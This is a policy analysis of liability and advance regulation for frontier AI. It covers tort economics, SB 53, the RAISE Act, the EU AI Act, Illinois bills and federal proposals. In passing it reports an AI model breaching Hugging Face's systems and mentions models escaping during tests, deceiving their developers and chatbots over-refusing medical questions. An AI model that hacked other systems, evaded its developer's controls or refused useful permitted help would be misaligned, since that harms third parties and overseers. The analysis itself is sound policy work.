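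| Expected cost | Developer doesn't investigate | Developer investigates |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | $0 | $5 million |
| Repair | $0 | 10% × $200 million = $20 million |
| Damages | 10% × 10% × $1 billion = $10 million | 10% × 60% × $500 million = $30 million |
| Developer's total | $10 million | $55 million |
| Society's total, counting all the harm | $100 million | $75 million |

Society would be better off if the developer investigated, but the developer would lose $45 million by investigating. This result depends on how much the investigation helps victims prove their cases. If they could always prove them without it, the developer's totals would equal society's, and the developer would investigate.

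Makers of other dangerous products face the same temptation, but American agencies can make them test their products, report hazards and issue recalls. Ramakrishnan argues that AI developers have had no comparable regulator to counter it. He sees no good reason to assume they are much more selfless than other manufacturers, though he doesn't think they are driven purely by self-interest.

He also considers ways to fix the problem within liability law. A legislature could make a developer that lost a lawsuit pay extra damages if it hadn't taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, hadn't hired independent investigators, or had skipped a precaution that a comparable rival used. After a catastrophe, it could also make the developer's directors pay personally if the developer hadn't hired independent investigators.

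In the example, there is a 1% chance both that the flaw exists and that victims win without the company's findings. To outweigh the $45 million, the extra damages would have to exceed $4.5 billion, which a rich developer could pay. But if the flaw would cause $100 billion of harm and the other figures stayed the same, the extra damages would have to exceed $200 billion, on top of the $100 billion in compensation. And if victims could never trace the harm to the developer, no award would be large enough.

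In the first case, a regulator that checked whether the developer had investigated could achieve the same result with a fine of just over $45 million, because it could impose the fine without a victim, a lawsuit or even a flaw. This is a strong reason to make investigation a duty in its own right. A developer could still comply by running a test it expected would find nothing, which is why Ramakrishnan wants independent checks.

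Ramakrishnan concludes that extra damages probably couldn't cancel out the incentive to stay ignorant. In September 2024, he argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed regulation might be premature, but he now thinks highly dangerous capabilities are emerging while the science of AI safety remains immature.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

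A law that imposes a duty to investigate must also specify who has that duty. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ramakrishnan and the policy analyst Dean Ball propose regulating frontier AI companies, regardless of the features of any particular model. A law could cover any company that spent more than, say, $1 billion a year on AI research. They think the regulator's main task is perhaps to reduce uncertainty about the risks. At a minimum, companies might have to disclose their riskiest activities and any dangerous capabilities they found. At most, officials could oversee them as closely as they oversee nuclear plants.

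A company-wide duty would cover dangers that aren't tied to any one finished model, such as a thief stealing the weights, an employee misusing an unreleased system, or a model escaping during a test. It would not apply to small firms, even if they built on powerful models.

Spending is only a rough guide to danger. A small company might copy a leading model's abilities cheaply, and a large one might spend billions on harmless products. A law could cover every big developer and any other company whose model had a specified dangerous ability, but officials would need a reliable way to test for that ability.

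A proposed California ballot measure would create an independent commission to regulate "frontier AI companies", defined partly by the scale of their research and development in the state (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026).

### What the law requires in late 2026

California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 came first, and the European Union's AI Act imposes broader duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across society:

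| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines for these developers from August 2026 |
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers with over $500 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Much the same companies | Developers of models with systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10^25 operations |
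| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report on new models | Publish and follow the same kind of framework, and report on new models | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks and protect models from theft |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

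SB 53 lets each company design its own safety practices and gives the state ways to check what the company says about them. Singer and colleagues call this "trust but verify" and argue that it produces evidence for better rules without locking today's methods into law. According to a California State Assembly summary, a developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company identifies catastrophic risks, when it considers them serious and what it does about them.

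The developer decides where to set the thresholds, which tests to run and how much risk to accept. It must keep its promises, so it can limit its obligations by promising little. The Attorney General enforces the law, and Schwarcz and Wolff point out that the $1 million limit on fines applies even to an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Investigating would cost the developer in the example $45 million, so a single $1 million fine would give it almost no incentive to investigate. A published violation could also hurt its reputation and help victims prove negligence.

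SB 53 does reduce developers' incentive to stay ignorant in one way. According to the California Legislature's summary, incident reports and assessments of the risks from models a company uses internally are exempt from the state's public records law. This makes it safer for a developer to tell officials what it has found, but it also prevents independent researchers from using that law to get the reports and assessments. Victims can still ask a court for the company's own documents.

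New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments in March 2026 brought it closer to California's SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' frameworks and transparency reports as identical, so New York also leaves the hard judgements to developers. The main difference is a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, and so could make the duties more specific without a new law. Only the state, not private citizens, can sue under the Act, according to Morrison Foerster's earlier summary, *New York Enacts the RAISE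 Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

The EU gives its regulator more power. The European Commission can demand documents, run its own tests, order a developer to reduce a serious risk and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw a model. A company with $50 billion in revenue could face a fine of $1.5 billion, more than enough to make the investigation in the example worthwhile. But the AI Act requires developers only to evaluate their models with up-to-date methods and reduce systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice adds detail. Most of the leading developers have signed it, but Meta has refused. Developers who follow the code still propose their own limits on acceptable risk, though the Commission can challenge them.

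Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 didn't cover OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, the law's first serious test. New York's definition of a reportable incident suggests how a law can miss such a breach. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a loss of control counts if it kills or injures someone. Deception by a model counts only if the model is subverting its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A model that broke into another company's systems without hurting anyone might meet neither condition, although a regulator trying to prevent a disaster would want to know about it.

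In November 2026, California published recommendations that would leave much less to developers (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Under them, the state would set minimum standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. The recommendations are not yet law, but Newsom has signed two bills that prepare for part of them. The bills set up a system of independent organisations to assess AI models and a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

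CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) describes a similar proposal, a bill for "speed limits" on AI development. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws. If Congress passed it, one federal regulator would have to decide which models were too dangerous to release, and its mistakes would affect the whole country.

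## How can liability and advance requirements be combined?

In his second 1984 paper, Shavell modelled how liability and regulation can make up for each other's weaknesses. The companies in the model know how much harm they could cause, but they have limited assets and victims don't always sue. The regulator can enforce a standard of care but can't tell the more dangerous companies from the safer ones, so it must set one standard for all of them.

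Suppose two developers each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster. The poorer has $20 billion in assets and a model that could do $100 billion of damage. The richer has $200 billion and a more capable model that could do $200 billion of damage. For either developer, a basic precaution costs $200 million and cuts the chance to 0.5%, and an extra one costs another $300 million and cuts it to 0.25%. The extra precaution prevents $500 million of expected harm from the more capable model but only $250 million from the other, so ideally only the richer developer would buy it. The table adds the cost of precautions to the expected harm that remains:

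| Rule | Poorer developer | Richer developer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | Buys neither: $1 billion | Buys both: $1 billion | $2 billion |
| Basic precaution compulsory, no liability | Buys basic: $700 million | Buys basic: $1.2 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Both compulsory, no liability | Buys both: $750 million | Buys both: $1 billion | $1.75 billion |
| Basic precaution compulsory, plus liability | Buys basic: $700 million | Buys both: $1 billion | $1.7 billion |

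The last rule is best because the regulator makes the poorer developer buy the basic precaution, and the threat of damages makes the richer one buy both. A regulator acting alone should require both precautions, but if developers are also liable for harm, it can require only the basic one.

In Shavell's example, companies could each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. Without liability, the best single standard requires each company to spend $86.12 on care. If each has $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, the best standard falls to $70 and affects only companies that could cause less than about $13,000 of harm. The rest already spend more than $70 to avoid damages. If each has $60,000 in assets and a 50% chance of being sued, the best standard is again $86.12, and liability adds nothing because no company would spend more than $86.12 to avoid damages.

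The result is the same if the richer developer has only a 50% chance of being held liable. The extra precaution then saves it $250 million, which is less than the precaution costs, so liability adds nothing and the regulator should require both precautions. Under the model, regulation alone is therefore best for harm that nobody could pay for or trace.

Shavell also considers a regulator with information about the danger that companies lack. If accidents would do $10,000 more harm than companies expect, the best standard in his example rises from $70 to $81. If they would do $10,000 less, no standard is needed, because fear of damages already makes companies careful enough. A standard is therefore most useful when developers are overconfident and the regulator has better evidence.

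Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson argue in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990) that a company facing negligence claims may take too little or too much care if it doesn't know how much a court will demand. Suppose a developer could pay for a $100 billion disaster. If one happened, the developer would have a 30% chance of being found careless without the basic precaution and a 25% chance with it. The precaution would save the developer $175 million in expected damages, which is less than it costs, so the developer skips it. But if the extra precaution would cut the chance of being found careless from 80% to 10%, it would save the developer $375 million. The developer would buy it for $300 million, although it prevents only $250 million of expected harm.

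A minimum standard corrects the first mistake. Kolstad and colleagues found, as Shavell had, that the regulator should set this standard lower than it would without liability. The standard doesn't correct the second mistake, and this is the best economic argument for letting a company cite its compliance with the rules as part of its defense in court.

### California's vetoed attempt

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that combined the two approaches. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Victims would have kept their existing rights to sue.

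Early versions of the bill let the Attorney General seek penalties for poor safety practices before any harm occurred. After objections from Anthropic and others, the legislature limited the main penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, though a court could still order a developer to stop before either occurred. The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, that would be $100 million, half the cost of the basic precaution.

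OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that Congress should regulate frontier AI. Anthropic said the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. California's later law, SB 53, kept the requirement to publish a safety framework but not the general duty of care.

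### Should obeying the rules excuse a company?

In most industries, obeying safety regulations doesn't protect a company from lawsuits. Shavell pointed out that this fits his model, in which the standard is deliberately low because liability gives companies a reason to take further precautions. In the two-developer case, the richer developer would buy only the basic precaution if doing so excused it from damages, and the total cost would rise from $1.7 billion to $1.9 billion.

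Two Illinois bills of 2026 took opposite positions. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, would excuse developers that meet its conditions. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, or SB 3261, would not:

| | SB 3444 | SB 3261 |
|---|---|---|
| Backed by | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Size of catastrophe | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage |
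| What the developer does | Publishes a safety protocol, follows it before release and publishes a report on the model | Publishes and follows a safety plan, and doesn't use or release a model that poses "unreasonable catastrophic risk" |
| Outside audit | Not required | Every year |
| Penalty | None set | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Lawsuits after a catastrophe | Barred unless the developer acted intentionally or recklessly | Unaffected |

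SB 3444's safety steps are conditions for protection, and a developer that ignores them loses only that protection. The developer writes its own protocol and has to publish only a "high-level summary" of its tests, thresholds and safeguards. It can skip even the summary for a model that it doesn't expect to differ much from one it has already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol can also qualify by accepting the EU's code of practice or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models.

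The protection covers catastrophes involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and those in which a model, without meaningful human intervention, does something that would be a crime if a person did it. It begins only when the harm is large enough, so a developer could be worse off for reducing the harm. A developer that limited a $1.2 billion disaster to $900 million would go from owing nothing to facing an ordinary lawsuit. And because recklessness normally means ignoring a known risk, a developer would be less exposed to liability if it never discovered the risk.

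According to Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, OpenAI said the Illinois bill would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The law professor Anat Lior told Munis that proving intent would be very hard, and that a company's state of mind usually doesn't matter for highly dangerous activities. Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible". PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) described OpenAI's support as a shift from mainly resisting restrictive bills.

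Lawsuits discourage developers from recording what they know. SB 3444 addresses this problem by removing nearly all liability for the largest harms, but it doesn't replace that liability with a regulator that can demand better precautions. Even the Price-Anderson Act, which caps the nuclear industry's liability, requires plant owners to hold insurance and share the cost of an accident.

SB 3261 would let the state act before anyone is hurt, and a developer's violation could help victims prove negligence later. The bill's text provides only for penalties that the Attorney General must seek in court, although Munis reported that it would make developers liable for harm to children. A developer that skipped the $200 million precaution would risk a fine of $1 million, so the bill would depend on auditors, bad publicity and existing liability to change the developer's decision.

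Neither bill became law. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that SB 3444 returned on 22 May to the committee that assigns bills, and FastDemocracy's *SB 3261* (2026) shows no Senate vote on SB 3261 by mid-May. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* adds that outside audits become compulsory in 2028 and that only the Attorney General can enforce the law. Victims can't sue under SB 315 itself, but unlike SB 3444's immunity, it doesn't block ordinary negligence claims.

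### Should catastrophic harm carry strict liability?

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a bill for state legislatures to copy. It is almost the reverse of SB 3444. Once an AI model has killed 100 people or done more than $1 billion of property damage, SB 3444 would excuse a developer that hadn't been reckless, while the institute's bill would make the developer pay even if it had taken every possible precaution. The institute's bill also covers substantial injury or illness to 500 people and significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

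The bill declares the development and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity, so victims wouldn't have to persuade a judge to extend that category to them. A developer couldn't defend itself by arguing that its model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. The Institute argues that care can't eliminate the risk, that victims can't absorb or insure against it, and that developers use contracts to pass liability to business customers who can do little to test the models. The bill would make such contracts unenforceable.

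The bill would also make every frontier developer in the supply chain that contributed to the dangerous capability liable for the whole loss, and those developers could then divide the cost among themselves. If a small frontier developer adapted a large one's model and then went bankrupt, victims could collect from the large one. A business that only used the model would owe nothing under the bill, though other laws would still apply to it.

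Victims would have six years to sue, starting when they discovered the injury or should have discovered it. But a developer that published a model's weights would be strictly liable only for foreseeable catastrophes within five years of the release. If attackers exploited a flaw from such a model 20 years later, the victims would have to rely on negligence or another existing claim.

The bill doesn't require insurance or a bond, so the developer with $20 billion would still skip the $200 million precaution. It also doesn't charge developers for near misses or help victims who don't know which model was involved.

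Its method of counting deaths could also cover more than sudden disasters. A developer would reach the threshold if its models together caused 100 deaths in 12 months. For a chatbot with a billion users, that is one death per ten million users, and a few bad answers about medicines or self-harm each week could be enough to reach it. The developer might respond by making the chatbot refuse to answer useful medical questions, which is Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability. Counting only deaths from a single event would avoid much of this problem, but a developer whose models caused many separate deaths would then escape strict liability for them.

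A model bill has no legal force until a legislature adopts it. Munis reports that Weil has worked with lawmakers in New York and Rhode Island on other bills to increase developers' liability.

### Should it be easier to sue?

The US Congress could keep fault as the usual basis of liability but make it easier to prove. The *AI LEAD Act*, introduced in September 2025 by Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would treat AI systems as products and let individuals, groups of individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue in federal court.

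Under the bill, a developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about its product. It would also be strictly liable for selling a defective and unreasonably dangerous system, including one that became dangerous through foreseeable misuse. A victim claiming careless design would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. That would be hard if nobody yet knew how to make the model safer, so the bill waives this requirement when the design is "manifestly unreasonable".

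Several provisions repair problems of proof and delay:

- A court could infer a defect from an incident of a kind that defects ordinarily cause, without evidence of a specific fault.
- The victim would have four years to sue after discovering both the harm and its cause, with no separate deadline counted from the date of sale.
- If the developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the victim could sue the business that deployed the system.
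- Financial losses would count as harm, so a victim of voice cloning could claim if they could identify the developer.

The bill also combines liability with regulation in the way Shavell recommends. If a system broke a safety law, the court would have to treat it as defective with respect to the risks the law was meant to reduce. If the system complied, the court could consider that but still find it defective. A careful developer would therefore get some credit for obeying the rules, but not the immunity in SB 3444.

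The bill's sponsors argue that it would encourage companies to design safer systems instead of rushing them to market (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). But the bill covers almost any software that uses algorithms to make predictions or recommendations, so a small company's scheduling tool would face the same rules as a frontier model. The bill also refers to harm to businesses, but its section on who may sue lists only individuals and government lawyers. And it doesn't ensure that anyone could pay for a catastrophe.

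A newer proposal, the draft CLAIM Act, would make it easier for victims to sue developers they have no relationship with. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft on 7 October 2026. It would also clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). But victims would still recover little from a developer that can't pay.

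Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy want to add criminal liability for hacking by AI agents. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that they introduced their bill the week before. The AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The bill would create two new kinds of liability, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). People who operate an agent would be liable if they knew it would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

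At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm said existing law is hard to apply to hacking by an AI agent when no person intended the crime. The bill would fill that gap, and prosecutors could act even if a victim, like Hugging Face, preferred not to sue. Murphy said executives could go to prison, which might deter someone whose company couldn't pay the damages. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators at the hearing argued that liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks.

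Every frontier developer knows that its models can hack, so most cases would depend on what counts as a reasonable safeguard. That would be especially hard to decide for models with published weights, because users can remove the safeguards. It would also be unusual to convict people of a serious crime for something they only should have known. Hawley disagrees with much of his own party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

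### Should an official be able to block a model?

Making it easier to sue doesn't help if the harm would be irreversible or too large for anyone to pay for. In September 2026, Senate negotiators led by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a bill to let the government block unsafe models. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and could go to federal court to challenge a decision to block a model, according to Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*.

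"Duty of care" is a term from negligence law, but an official could enforce this duty before anyone was hurt. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. An official who knew about the $200 million precaution could then insist on it.

This works only if the official has good evidence, and the negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted the national laboratories to test whether models could enable cyberattacks or help someone make biological or nuclear weapons. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, expected the disputes to make progress difficult, although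 the bill still seemed the most likely route to legislation that year. Stan noted that the negotiators had published no text by mid-September.

Anthropic gave lawmakers a draft AI safety bill, which Politico obtained in October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if the model threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that the bill would effectively make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model.

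Critics called the proposal autocratic and accused technology companies of deciding how many deaths were acceptable, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic’s AI Bill* (2026). The complaint about numbers is weak because any law about catastrophes has to define them, and California's SB 53 uses the same figures. The requirement that the danger be imminent is a more serious restriction. If "imminent" means likely to happen soon, officials couldn't block a model with a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, even though the expected harm is $1 billion. A court could refuse an injunction for much the same reason.

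A power to block a release is weaker than a licensing requirement because the release goes ahead unless the government acts, even if officials are short of staff or haven't finished testing. Developers may prefer this because it avoids long delays, but the public bears the risk of an official's mistake or inaction. A power that covered only releases would not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, which happened during a test.

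### Should federal law displace state law?

The Senate negotiators also wanted pre-emption, which would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. A House draft released in June 2026 by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte went further in some respects. It would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

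The case for a single federal rule is that a developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere. It gains little from reporting the same incident to several states under different deadlines, and the strictest large state could in effect set the rules for the whole country. A federal agency could also use classified information about weapons that state officials can't see.

The main risk is that Congress could remove state protections without adequately replacing them. A federal rule can be a floor that states may build on or a ceiling that they may not exceed. The AI LEAD Act would be a floor, because it overrides only conflicting state laws and allows stronger ones. SB 3444 would have yielded to any overlapping federal law, which would also have ended the immunity it granted.

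Federal law can displace state lawsuits as well as state regulations, and small differences in a statute's wording can decide the result. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit over the design of a heart catheter that had burst inside a patient. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the device, and Congress had barred states from imposing different safety requirements on such devices. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, a musician who had lost an arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug won her case, although the FDA had approved the drug's warning label. Congress had passed no similar provision for prescription drugs.

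Under the House draft's wording, a state law that made frontier developers strictly liable could count as "targeting" AI development. An ordinary negligence claim probably wouldn't, because negligence law also applies to drivers and doctors. A broader ban could block both. If Congress also required developers only to publish safety plans, developers nationwide would have something close to SB 3444's immunity, possibly without its exception for recklessness.

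The medical-device rule is easier to defend because the FDA reviews the evidence for a risky device before anyone can sell it. Similar protection for AI would make more sense if a federal agency had tested the model, required specific precautions and kept the power to withdraw its approval. Even then, the agency could miss a danger the developer knew about, so Congress could deny protection to developers that withheld evidence.

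Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026. Its term ends on 3 January 2027, after which sponsors would have to reintroduce them. New York's RAISE Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect that month, so any later federal law that overrode state laws would remove rules already in force.
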